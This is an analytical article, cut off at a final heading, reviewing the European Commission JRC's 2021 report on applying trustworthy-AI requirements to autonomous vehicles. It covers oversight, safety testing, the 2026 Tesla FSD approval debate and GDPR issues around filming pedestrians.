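# "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles": the European Commission Joint Research Centre's 2021 report

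## How the report came about and how it was made

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software detects its surroundings with cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar), predicts what other people are about to do, and steers and brakes in response. Much of it is machine learning, which engineers train on recorded examples instead of writing out every rule. The European Union treats such a vehicle as both a car and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Manufacturers need an official certificate before selling a new car model, and in 2021 the EU was drafting a separate law for AI systems.

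*Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* works out what a general EU checklist for trustworthy AI would require of a self-driving vehicle. David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez wrote it as researchers at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, which published it in December 2021 under the number JRC127051. They wrote for policy makers, people in industry and researchers, including readers with no background in automated driving. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not state Commission policy, but Fernández Llorca and Gómez hoped to influence policy and offered their work as a "humble contribution" to future EU rules for these vehicles. They also warned against taking the word "trustworthy" literally. They use it to mean a framework of principles, requirements and criteria, which has little to do with how people feel about riding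 in the car.

### Two lines of EU policy

The checklist came out of the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018. To help carry out the strategy, the Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which published ethics guidelines in 2019. The group held that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. From fundamental rights it derived four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and from the principles seven requirements:

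- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

A requirement like "transparency" is too broad to check off directly, so in 2020 the group issued the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire. It breaks the seven requirements into smaller questions, such as whether users might rely on the system too much, whether the system has a stop button, and whether outsiders can report a vulnerability.

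In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, a binding law with requirements for high-risk uses of AI, which the EU adopted in 2024. Fernández Llorca and Gómez later pointed out in a short Joint Research Centre policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), that the proposed requirements were based on a subset of the AI HLEG's seven. In 2021 they had no agreed definition of "high-risk" to work from, and in the report's abstract they say only that one can "intuitively" consider the setting high-risk. They give a better argument in the body of the report, which is that these vehicles operate in public space and can kill or injure people who never agreed to take part.

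The second, older line is type-approval, the certification that a vehicle model meets EU rules, which goes back to a 1970 directive. Legislators provided an exemption for automation that the rules did not foresee, first in a 2007 directive and then in Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858. A member state could make its own ad hoc safety assessment and, if the EU granted an exemption on that basis, approve the vehicle, which could then be sold like any other. Fernández Llorca and Gómez grant that this kept the law from blocking new technology, but they complain that it left "too many unknowns" about what such a vehicle had to be able to do.

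Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 was the first EU type-approval act to define automated and fully automated vehicles. Article 11 listed six specific requirements for them and required the Commission to adopt uniform procedures and technical specifications for their approval. The Commission had not yet done so when the JRC report came out, although United Nations regulations with legal effect in the EU covered some areas, including automated lane keeping. The authors saw an opportunity to build the requirements for trustworthy AI into the detailed rules that the Commission had to write anyway.

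### What counts as an autonomous vehicle

"Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" had to define what it was assessing before it could apply the checklist. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, which first issued it in 2014 and revised it in 2018 and 2021. It runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and covers the moment-to-moment work of driving (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it), but not choosing the destination. The levels differ in how much of this work the system does and in who has to act when something fails or when the vehicle reaches the limits of its operational design domain, the roads, weather, times and other conditions for which its makers designed the system.

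Following an earlier proposal, Fernández Llorca and Gómez group the six levels into driving modes, named so that the person in the seat knows what their job is.

| SAE level | What the system does | Example from the report | Driving mode | Human's role | Human's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving | Conventional car | Manual | Driver | Full |
| 1 | Steering or speed, not both at once | Adaptive cruise control | Assisted | Assisted driver | Full |
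| 2 | Steering and speed, under the driver's supervision | Tesla's Autopilot | Assisted | Assisted driver | Full |
| 3 | All the driving within its domain, with a person ready to take over on request | Automated lane keeping | Automated | Backup driver | Shared |
| 4 | All the driving within its domain, including bringing the vehicle to safety | Driverless robotaxi | Autonomous | Passenger | None |
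| 5 | The same, with no limit on conditions | None beyond the laboratory | Autonomous | Passenger | None |

The levels describe features, and one car can have features at different levels. A parking system may count as Level 4 by day and Level 3 at night. The report therefore rates the technology's maturity in ranges, on a readiness scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). It rates Level 3 at 5 to 9, Level 4 at 4 to 7 and Level 5 at 1 to 4.

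The row for Level 3 is the least clear. SAE does not specify what should happen if the backup driver ignores a take-over request, the system's signal that a person must resume driving or bring the vehicle to safety. "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" is also inconsistent about who is responsible. Its scheme lists responsibility at this level as "shared", but it later describes the user as "ultimately responsible for any kind of failure" and concludes that the backup driver must pay attention almost all the time, which sounds much like Level 2. It calls Level 3 confusing, and a transitional step that may be necessary but is not desirable.

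They object to Level 5 for a different reason. A companion brief from the Joint Research Centre describes a Level 5 vehicle as one that performs all driving functions "under all conditions". Fernández Llorca and Gómez doubt that an unlimited domain could be acceptable, technically or legally, since some conditions will always be beyond what a system can handle. But if every system has a limited domain, Levels 4 and 5 differ only in the size of that domain and the boundary between them is arbitrary, which is why they use the term "ill-defined". They would prefer levels or sub-levels that specify the domain, but they still keep SAE's scale as a solid basis and use "autonomous" for both Levels 4 and 5.

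SAE discourages the word "autonomous" because even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and obey their users, and so do not govern themselves. "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" argues that the SAE levels cover only manoeuvring and vehicle control. The user still decides where to go at every level, so calling the driving autonomous does not imply that the user has lost that choice.

Next they divide the vehicle's AI into five layers. Imagine a car coming up behind a parked delivery van.

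1. *Localisation* works out where the car is. Satellite positioning gives a rough answer, and matching the sensor data against a detailed map narrows it down to the right lane, within a few centimetres.
2. *Scene understanding* detects the van and the courier beside it, and predicts whether the courier will step into the road.
3. *Path planning* settles whether to wait or to overtake, and along what line.
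4. *Control* turns that line into steering, acceleration and braking, and corrects the car when it drifts off.
5. *User interaction* covers the message to the passenger about the delay, a light or sound meant for the courier, or a take-over request to a backup driver.

Each layer may contain several AI systems, and an error early in the chain affects everything after it. The authors could have assessed each layer separately (trustworthy localisation, trustworthy planning and so on), but they chose to assess the vehicle as a whole. ALTAI's word "user" was also hard to apply, because a vehicle has people inside it and also external road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, who deal with it without having chosen to. Their interests can conflict, and for many items on the list the answer depends on which group one considers. The authors did not decide whether prototypes being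 tested in real traffic should meet the criteria as strictly as vehicles on sale.

### Seventy criteria and one chart

The working list has 70 coded criteria: 11 for human agency and oversight, 22 for robustness and safety, 6 for privacy, 5 for transparency, 10 for fairness, 8 for societal and environmental well-being and 8 for accountability. The authors reviewed the research they considered most solid and recent under each requirement. They then labelled each criterion in a one-page chart as critical in the near future, important somewhat later, or having an impact only in the long run.

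The chart shows the maturity, relevance and time horizon of each criterion. The summary describes these as "quantified", but the note under the chart accurately describes it as a "qualitative interpretation and representation". "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" reports no scoring rule and no survey of experts. For the literature review, it gives no search terms and no rule for which studies to include. A second team therefore could not repeat the exercise to check whether it got the same chart.

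Even with a proper scoring procedure, the labels would still be a problem, because the chart uses one scale for three different properties: maturity, relevance and time horizon. An example is the fallback plan, which is what the vehicle does when its system fails. The report treats general safety as "by far the most important requirement" for developers and policy makers, and finds that methods for testing fallback plans are still in their infancy. Fallback plans are therefore highly relevant and very immature, which a single label cannot convey. A policy maker would want to know both, because an urgent problem calls for a rule if a solution is ready and for research first if it is not.

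The prose is more informative than the chart, but its coverage is uneven. Robustness and safety get about nine pages, while accountability gets less than two. "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" sets out in its introduction to analyse each criterion "independently and in detail", yet it covers the ethics review board, risk training, outside reporting of vulnerabilities and redress in one short paragraph, on the grounds that these should work no differently for vehicles than for other AI. That may well be true, but it leaves some criteria with only a clause to explain their place in the chart.

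Seven named experts reviewed the text, four from the JRC and three from the Commission's justice department. None came from a carmaker, a type-approval authority or a group representing pedestrians or disabled travellers, although stakeholder participation is one of the 70 criteria. The chart is therefore the informed opinion of two researchers after in-house review. This doesn't make the judgements wrong, and people who draft Commission law are useful reviewers.

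"Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" gives conflicting accounts of how feasible it is to assess the whole vehicle. Early on, it justifies this approach as less comprehensive and "therefore more feasible" than going layer by layer. In its conclusions, it describes holistic approaches as the most appropriate but also "the most complex to implement", and says that narrower ones may be a better first step. The contradiction is partly verbal, because "holistic" first means treating the vehicle's layers together and later means treating the seven requirements together. But the report's own assessment did both, so its advice to start with something smaller still departs from the approach it took.

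### An earlier attempt

Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first attempt to apply the seven requirements to autonomous vehicles. According to Robohub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021), an independent expert group had already made 20 recommendations to the Commission on the ethics of such vehicles, arranged by topics such as road safety and dilemmas. The JRC report draws on that group's work repeatedly. The group did not go through the seven requirements one by one, so its work does not contradict their claim.

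A more similar study, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), appeared in March 2021, but the JRC report's reference list does not include it. The study applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network examines the camera image, and the car brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. A separate check, the "safety cage", rejects images too unlike the training data. SMIRK is a Level 2 system, with a human driver at the wheel throughout.

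The team answered the questionnaire in three rounds. Two students drafted the answers, two researchers revised them with an explicit focus on ethics, and four people from an industrial partner checked the result. The team invented a supplier, "Company X", to answer for the product. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because many answers describe what a conscientious company would do rather than what a real company did.

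They found most of ALTAI applicable. They set aside the questions about social interaction with the AI, accessibility and communication with users, because a braking system interacts with the rest of the car and the carmaker designs what the driver sees. They also dropped the requirement on society and the environment as too large for one supplier, and the question on redress because the driver remains responsible. For the next edition of ALTAI, they recommended separate versions for different stages of development, adaptations to particular industries, and a clearer structure with less repetition.

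So the JRC report was not the first attempt to apply ALTAI to a road vehicle. Its claim to be first holds in the narrower sense that it covers whole vehicles, up to full autonomy. This difference affects both redress and detection errors. Redress does not apply at Level 2 because a driver is responsible for the car. At Level 4, under the JRC scheme, the human has no responsibility, and redress becomes one of the hardest questions on the list. Borg and colleagues judged false alarms the main hazard for SMIRK because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but that reasoning fails when there is no driver. In a way, the JRC report is the industry adaptation that Borg and colleagues had asked for nine months earlier.

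Comparing the two also gives a rough check on how consistently people answer ALTAI's questions. On the type of human oversight, Borg and colleagues classify their Level 2 system as "human-on-the-loop", where a person monitors. Fernández Llorca and Gómez put Level 2 under "human-in-the-loop", where the system waits for human commands, and reserve "human-on-the-loop" for Level 3. Two careful teams using the same questionnaire disagreed on a basic classification, as one would expect without written scoring rules. The comparison also reveals a small slip in the JRC list, which has 22 questions under robustness and safety where Borg and colleagues number 21. The extra question, about mistaking an AI for a human, has no obvious connection to the items on cyberattacks and repeats word for word a criterion under human agency and autonomy, so the true total for the whole list is probably 69.

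The Joint Research Centre's 2022 policy brief, a condensed version of the report, reprinted the chart but dropped the claim to have quantified anything. The brief describes a "qualitative methodology" and requirements at very different levels of maturity, and it calls for a discussion among many stakeholders to define what each requirement should mean for vehicles. For *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) brought in co-authors from outside the JRC and took the narrower approach that the 2021 conclusions had recommended. They covered only cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness, which fall under three of the original seven requirements.

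## Human oversight, robustness and proof of safety

Human oversight and technical robustness take up about half of the assessment in "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles", and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. A vehicle's makers have less to prove about its software if an alert person can correct its mistakes, but without that person they must show in advance that it drives safely enough. Fernández Llorca and Gómez found that people supervise automation badly and that nobody has a practical way to measure how safe a self-driving car is.

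### The feeling of being in control

The report's chapter on oversight starts with the *sense of agency*, the feeling that one controls one's actions and their consequences. Several studies it cites found that this feeling weakens as automation increases. This can lead to disuse, because people who strongly want to control the driving are less inclined to use a self-driving car at all. It can also lead to over-reliance, where a driver who feels uninvolved stops paying attention and then struggles when the car hands back control. Fernández Llorca and Gómez want designers to use displays, sounds and controls to calibrate the feeling so that neither happens.

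People's sense of agency, the feeling that they caused a result, is hard to calibrate without a good way to measure it. Questionnaires rely on people's subjective ratings of what they felt earlier. Laboratory researchers also measure how long the gap between an action and its result seems, since it seems shorter to people who feel they caused the result, but these measurements are noisy. Another method compares how strongly people feel sensations they cause themselves with how strongly they feel those that come from outside, but it does not suit continuous activities such as driving.

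The feeling of control is also a doubtful goal in itself. Some pedestrian crossings have placebo buttons, which do nothing when pressed. They discourage people from crossing at the wrong moment by making them feel they have some influence. Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention these buttons when they ask how a driverless car should communicate with pedestrians. But the buttons work by giving people a false belief about their control, which is hard to reconcile with respect for human autonomy, the principle behind this requirement.

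### Drivers, passengers and pedestrians as overseers

Oversight also depends on the person's role. Assisted drivers are in the loop, and a Level 3 backup driver, who supervises, is on the loop. Passengers at Levels 4 and 5 are "out of the loop" because they do not supervise the driving.

The report then extends the idea to people outside the car. If a pedestrian steps into the road away from any crossing and a driverless car brakes or steers to avoid them, Fernández Llorca and Gómez count this as a direct intervention in the car's decisions, which makes the pedestrian the human on the loop. They expect some people to abuse this ability. Someone who steps out in front of a human driver takes a risk, since the driver may be distracted or expect the pedestrian to wait. If a driverless car always stops, that risk seems to vanish, and pedestrians could slow driverless traffic considerably. Fernández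 Llorca and Gómez suggest education and law as remedies but don't say what the law should forbid.

This is a fair warning about traffic, but "oversight" seems the wrong word for it. An overseer watches for failures and can correct them. A pedestrian can stop the car only if it detects them, so they lose this control when the system fails, which is when they need it. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes a 2018 crash of this kind, in which a self-driving test vehicle struck a pedestrian. The system detected her and predicted her path only a few seconds before impact, too late for the operator inside to use the emergency brake.

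At Level 3, a backup driver may in theory read or work until a take-over request arrives. Fernández Llorca and Gómez think the job takes almost constant attention, because the driver must respond in time to any relevant failure and may even have to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition* (such as a stop at the roadside). At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres a second, so a driver who needs, say, eight seconds to put down a phone and make sense of the traffic will have travelled more than 260 metres.

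The argument holds only if systems sometimes fail without warning. If a system always detected its limits early enough to request help in time, the driver could safely look away between requests. The report does not estimate how often systems fail without detecting it, so it does not establish how much attention Level 3 requires from the driver.

Research on take-over requests has mostly compared lights, sounds and vibrations, usually in simulators, and timed drivers' reactions. Reaction times depend on how distracted the driver is, what else they are doing and whether they have handled earlier requests. A detailed display of what the car has detected and plans to do can help a driver understand it, but may be of little use when they have to take over quickly. "Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" suggests using a simple colour or number in those cases to show the system's confidence. It also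 favours minimum training standards for drivers, and points to the extensive training that pilots receive on automation.

### Tesla's supervised system in Europe

In 2026 European regulators had to decide how far to rely on a supervising driver. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for the Netherlands in April. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel while the car steers, but they must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any time (electrive, *EU approval for Tesla FSD remains uncertain*, 2026). Despite the system's name, RDW says it "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains legally responsible (cited in Connected Automated Driving, *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*).

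RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment and testing. The Dutch authority concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, and credited this to "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver. The car warns inattentive drivers and can temporarily lock them out of the system. The Dutch case for safety therefore depends largely on human oversight. But Fernández Llorca and Gómez list three kinds of distraction: of the hands, the eyes and the mind. The approval permits drivers to take their hands off the wheel, and monitoring equipment can check where they are looking much more easily than what they are thinking about.

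The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, opposed a wider approval. ETSC argued in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology already compulsory in the EU. It added that US federal authorities were investigating the American version for running red lights and failing to warn drivers, and that drivers could set the system to exceed the speed limit.

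RDW and ETSC could both be right, because RDW compares the system with other driver assistance, while ETSC asks whether it improves on an ordinary driver in a car with the compulsory equipment. A system could outperform other driver assistance without improving on that driver. RDW's claim that the system makes a positive contribution to road safety also covers only proper use, which excludes over-reliance. RDW says in its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* that the US and EU versions are not comparable. If so, the US investigations prove little about European cars, and Tesla cannot use its American mileage to prove that those cars are safe.

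Tesla then sought approval for the whole EU. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts in April that the company expected "a lot of other countries" to approve the system. In emails, some European regulators expressed marked scepticism about the technology and its stated benefits, according to Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). ETSC also objected to the procedure. According to its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, a yes vote would oblige the Commission to propose changes to the UN rules on assisted driving. A committee that meets behind closed doors to consider one product would therefore in effect set policy for others.

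The committee met twice without voting, and the Commission postponed the next meeting to 15 December. Meanwhile, under pressure from France, Germany and other countries, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring, renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and lowered the maximum speed drivers can set from 50% to 10% above the speed limit. France, which had been among the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted.

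Tesla's changes partly address the complaints about speed and attention, but they do not provide the real-world safety evidence from Dutch roads that ETSC wanted before other countries followed.

### Attacks, updates and safe stops

When nobody supervises the driving, the system must cope with whatever goes wrong, including deliberate attacks. Attackers may target the car from outside, through its sensors, its communication links or objects placed around it, or from inside, through its networks and control units. Fernández Llorca and Gómez consider complete protection impossible. Besides technical defences, they recommend teaching users to expect attacks and prepare for the consequences, although a passenger without a steering wheel could do little except ask the car to stop.

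"Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles" is firmest in opposing cars that adjust their own software as they drive. This is feasible, but the report says it "must be avoided" even with software that supervises the changes, because the car on the road would no longer be the one that the authorities had tested. Engineers may still need to retrain a system when the world changes, for example when pedestrians start wearing masks. They can do this offline, by collecting data, updating the software and installing the new version. Offline updates raise a milder version of the same problem, and the report says the approval authority should consider retesting after any "substantial" one. It does not say how to recognise a substantial update, and even a small change to a machine-learning model can affect its behaviour in situations that its engineers did not expect.

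The car also has to do something safe when its system fails. SAE gives no acceptance criteria for a minimal risk condition, and according to the report, probably no one could define one for all roads. Stopping in the lane may be reasonable on a quiet street and very dangerous on a motorway.

### How safe is safe enough?

The report leaves open how much safer than a human driver an autonomous vehicle should be. The figures it cites range from 75–90% safer to a hundred times safer. Fernández Llorca and Gómez suspect that people demand more safety than they otherwise would because most think they drive better than average and many distrust algorithms. They ask whether society could accept a vehicle only as safe as the average driver, or slightly safer, since even a 10% improvement could save hundreds of thousands of lives. They therefore advise industry and policy makers to "calibrate the message".

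There is a good case for deploying autonomous vehicles before they are perfect, but the public's reluctance is not necessarily a bias. The average for human drivers includes those who are drunk or exhausted, so a sober, careful driver may be less safe in a vehicle that only matches that average. Total risk can also fall while the risk to one group of road users rises. Fernández Llorca and colleagues later noted that the Commission's ethics experts would consider deployment unethical in that case.

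Whatever the threshold, somebody has to show that a vehicle meets it. The report relies here on a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, who asked how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Their human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true death rate were *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be about e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than the benchmark, this chance must be at most 5% when *r* equals the benchmark:

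*n* = ln(20) / *r* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Stricter targets require proportionally more miles. Even without a death, it would take 1.1 billion miles to show that a fleet is 75% safer than the benchmark, and 27.5 billion to show that it is a hundred times safer. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same throughout, so after each substantial software update it is unclear whether the earlier miles still count.

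Measuring safety by more common events takes far less driving. For a type of injury crash a hundred times as frequent as a death, the same formula gives 2.75 million miles, which 300 cars driving 300 miles a day would cover in about a month. A driverless fleet can therefore provide strong evidence about injuries long before it can provide much about deaths. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate requires assuming that driverless cars and human drivers have a similar mix of mild and severe crashes. The benchmark must also come from similar roads, since a national average that includes motorways and country lanes is a poor comparison for a fleet that operates in one city.

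### Four ways to test a car

Since regulators cannot wait for billions of miles, they have to combine other kinds of evidence. The report compares four methods of testing.

| Method | What testers do | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the driving software in a virtual world | Any situation, repeated exactly and cheaply | Realistic physics and human behaviour |
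| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Connect a real car on a test bed to simulated traffic | A real vehicle with full control of the scene | Human behaviour, and some of simulation's efficiency |
| Test track | Drive towards dummies and moving targets | Real physics in selected dangerous situations | Variety and human behaviour |
| Open road | Drive in ordinary traffic | Real people behaving normally | Control, repetition and most rare or dangerous events |

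The UN rules for automated lane keeping combine simulation and audits with track tests and a road drive, which the report compares to a driving test. Even together, these methods do not show how the car responds to real people's behaviour in the most dangerous situations, because real people appear only on the open road, where testers cannot safely stage a near-collision. This matters most for software that predicts what people will do, since a simple dummy does not reproduce cues such as a pedestrian turning their head before crossing.

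Manufacturers that know the test scenarios in advance can also optimise the car for them without making it any safer in traffic. The report describes track tests as especially vulnerable to this, because testers repeat a small number of scenarios under strict conditions. It proposes random starting conditions, which make such tuning harder but prevent tests from being repeated exactly. To represent human behaviour more realistically, it suggests more lifelike dummies and virtual reality, in which real people can walk through a simulated street without danger.

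### Where to set a pedestrian detector

Some safety questions would remain even with perfect tests. A pedestrian detector gives each object a score, and the car brakes if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more pedestrians but also makes the car brake more often for shadows and signs. For example, a fleet might meet 1,000 pedestrians who are about to enter its path and a million harmless objects that its detector could mistake for pedestrians. All numbers in this example are invented.

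| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected | 900 | 990 |
| Pedestrians missed | 100 | 10 |
| False brakings | 10 | 500 |
| Share of brakings for a real pedestrian | 99% | 66% |

The low threshold prevents 90 misses and adds 490 false brakings. If one in 50 false brakings led to a rear-end collision, that would mean about ten extra collisions. Engineers can supply these numbers, but the numbers don't determine how many rear-end collisions are worth accepting to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The two errors also harm different people, since misses mostly hurt pedestrians and false brakings mostly hurt people in cars. This is why Fernández Llorca and Gómez call the threshold a policy decision as well as a technical one, and want policy makers to say which error matters more.

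The right balance between false alarms and missed detections can change with the level of automation, because the SMIRK team's reason for worrying most about false alarms does not apply to a driverless car. A better detector would reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to choose its threshold.

### What the later work changed

In March 2022 the JRC held an online workshop on testing AI in vehicles, with 36 participants. Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, more bluntly than the 2021 report, that physical tests are not enough and that manufacturers should also provide evidence of good AI safety engineering. One reason is that cars may fail in situations other than those where people struggle, so an examiner who picks scenarios that are hard for human drivers may learn little about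 the car. The workshop also gave explanations of AI decisions a role in testing. For example, an explanation method could help to tell whether a car stopped because it recognised a pedestrian or because of some artificial feature of the test.

"Testing autonomous vehicles and AI", the 2024 paper by Fernández Llorca and colleagues, gives more weight to what happens after approval. Under older vehicle rules, a car complies if it passes a few precise tests. Newer rules set requirements for a wide range of conditions, and authorities can retest cars already on sale under any of those conditions. A car tuned to one standard dummy could therefore fail a later test with a pedestrian in different clothes. EU rules for fully automated vehicles also require manufacturers to monitor and report on safety in service. ETSC also wants independent investigations of crashes that involve automated or assisted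 driving, as in aviation, because a software fault can affect every car that runs the same system.

The paper is also more critical than the 2021 report of the usual accuracy scores for prediction software. The report listed measures of the distance between a predicted path and the real one. When software offers several possible paths, a common method scores only the best, so a model could score well with one good guess among twenty, even if the others ran through walls or other people. The paper instead favours searching for realistic situations in which a model fails. In one example, shifting a pedestrian's recorded path by less than 5 cm was enough to make the software predict a collision. In another, researchers altered road layouts by computer until models predicted that cars would leave the road, then found similar real places in Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where a model also failed.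 These experiments tested prediction software on its own, so they do not show how often a complete vehicle, with other sensors and emergency braking, would have recovered from the error.

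## Privacy, transparency and fairness

Software that predicts whether a pedestrian will step into the road has to learn from recordings of real pedestrians, most of whom never knew a car was filming them. According to Fernández Llorca and Gómez, these recordings can reveal faces, number plates and where people were at a given time. They add that the system may also hold data from inside the car, including destinations, voices, traffic offences and signs of the driver's health or mood. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all of this data if someone can link it to an identifiable person.

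### Filming people who cannot consent

Consent is easier to get from passengers, because they can agree in an app before the trip. Fernández Llorca and Gómez advise against asking for consent during the trip, since a Level 3 backup driver might have to take over while reading the request. Manufacturers don't need consent for data they are legally required to process. For example, the UN rules for automated lane keeping require the car to check the driver's gaze and head movements.

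A driverless car cannot ask everyone on the pavement for consent to film them, and its cameras will have recorded passers-by before they can read a notice on its door. The report suggests marking driverless cars with a colour code and a company logo so that people can look up online who is responsible for the data. It also argues that consent might not be needed at all if the car processed its images in real time, kept only anonymous results, such as the position and likely path of "a pedestrian", and never stored or transmitted the images.

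This argument overrates consent, which is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. In its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, expects consent to work only in "rather exceptional cases" when cameras monitor unknown people. Private companies usually rely on legitimate interest instead. The company must need the footage for a real purpose, and that purpose must outweigh the interests of the people filmed. A carmaker would therefore probably not need bystanders' consent, even to store the footage, but it would have to pass this balancing test whether or not it stored anything. Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention in passing that companies may have grounds other than consent, which is closer to the law than the argument about real-time processing.

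Deleting images immediately helps a company pass the test because it reduces the intrusion, but the law still applies to the car. The Board's *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) count collecting, consulting and using data as processing, whether or not anyone stores it. The JRC report takes much of its privacy advice from these guidelines, but they do not cover filming public places, on the grounds that national laws differ.

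The video guidelines mainly cover fixed surveillance cameras but include two examples from cars. The GDPR does not apply to a parking camera if its makers build or adjust it to collect nothing that could identify anyone. Constantly filming traffic with a dashcam in case of an accident seriously interferes with people's rights, and the wish for evidence cannot justify it. A self-driving car falls between the two, since it needs detailed images of people to drive but does not need to keep them.

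In December 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that a Stockholm transport company was collecting data directly from passengers when its ticket inspectors filmed them with body cameras. Observing people counts as direct collection even if they do nothing and don't know about it, so the company has to give them certain information immediately. The company had argued that the collection was indirect, which would have changed when and how much it had to tell passengers. The cameras ran throughout the inspectors' shifts (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026) and by default overwrote their recordings after one minute (A&O Shearman, *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, 2026). According to the Court of Justice's press release *GDPR* (2025), a warning sign can carry the most important points if the rest is easy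 to find elsewhere.

The ruling concerns the duty to inform people, not the legal ground for filming them, and it leaves open how the rules apply to a camera that stores nothing. But it makes it hard to argue that footage is exempt from the GDPR because it is soon deleted. It also fits the report's idea of a mark on the car backed up by a website. In 2020 the Commission's expert group on ethics had gone further, proposing street signs, sounds or messages on wearable devices to alert people entering an area where cars collect data. Street signs can inform people before they are filmed, although under the Board's guidelines a company cannot use signs to show that people should have expected to be filmed. People also have a right to object to surveillance based on legitimate interest, but it is hard to see how a pedestrian would use it against a passing car.

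### Replacing faces and number plates

Developers need to store footage for training. The simplest privacy protection is to blur faces and number plates, as Google does in Street View. This works for software that locates the car, which relies on buildings and other fixed objects. Developers can even erase the people and fill in the background.

Blurring faces can spoil the training data for a pedestrian detector. If every person in the training images has a blurred face, the detector may learn to recognize people by the blur, which real pedestrians don't have. Blurring also hides where someone is looking, which helps to predict whether they have noticed the car and are about to cross.

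De-identification replaces a person's face with an artificial one. Many methods use generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones, until the results look natural. The new face is not that of a real person, but it keeps the original's apparent age, sex, skin tone, expression and gaze. De-identification also replaces the number on a number plate with a random one in the same format. Developers can change a vehicle's colour or make while keeping its type.

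Fernández Llorca and Gómez conclude that data protection law "would no longer apply" to properly de-identified images. This is true if nobody can identify the person in the image. But de-identification is useful because it preserves so much of the image, and replacing a face does not hide a distinctive coat, or the fact that someone leaves a particular house at eight every morning. The more details developers keep for the prediction software, the more there is to recognise. The legal conclusion therefore assumes that data can already be anonymised without losing relevant information, which Fernández Llorca and Gómez call the most important challenge.

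A second recent judgment suggests that the answer can also depend on who holds the images. The Court of Justice (2025) considered pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace identifying details. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent them to a third party in this form. Whether such data are personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* (2025). By analogy, a university that receives only altered street scenes might not hold personal data, even though the carmaker that keeps the originals does.

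The carmaker would still have duties towards the people it filmed. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the collector's position at the time of collection, regardless of whether the university can later identify them. The car must film a real face before software can replace it, so the filming and the editing both need a legal ground, whether or not the finished image counts as personal data.

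The expert group warned that algorithms can infer disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation even from anonymous data, and asked for new rules to cover this.

The GDPR also limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. Fernández Llorca and Gómez doubt that developers can fully comply yet, because nobody can know in advance which recordings will make a car safer. They describe the engineering problem fairly, but their reasoning would allow a company to keep almost any data. Under the European Data Protection Board's video guidelines, "safety" alone is too vague a purpose for surveillance.

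### Records and explanations

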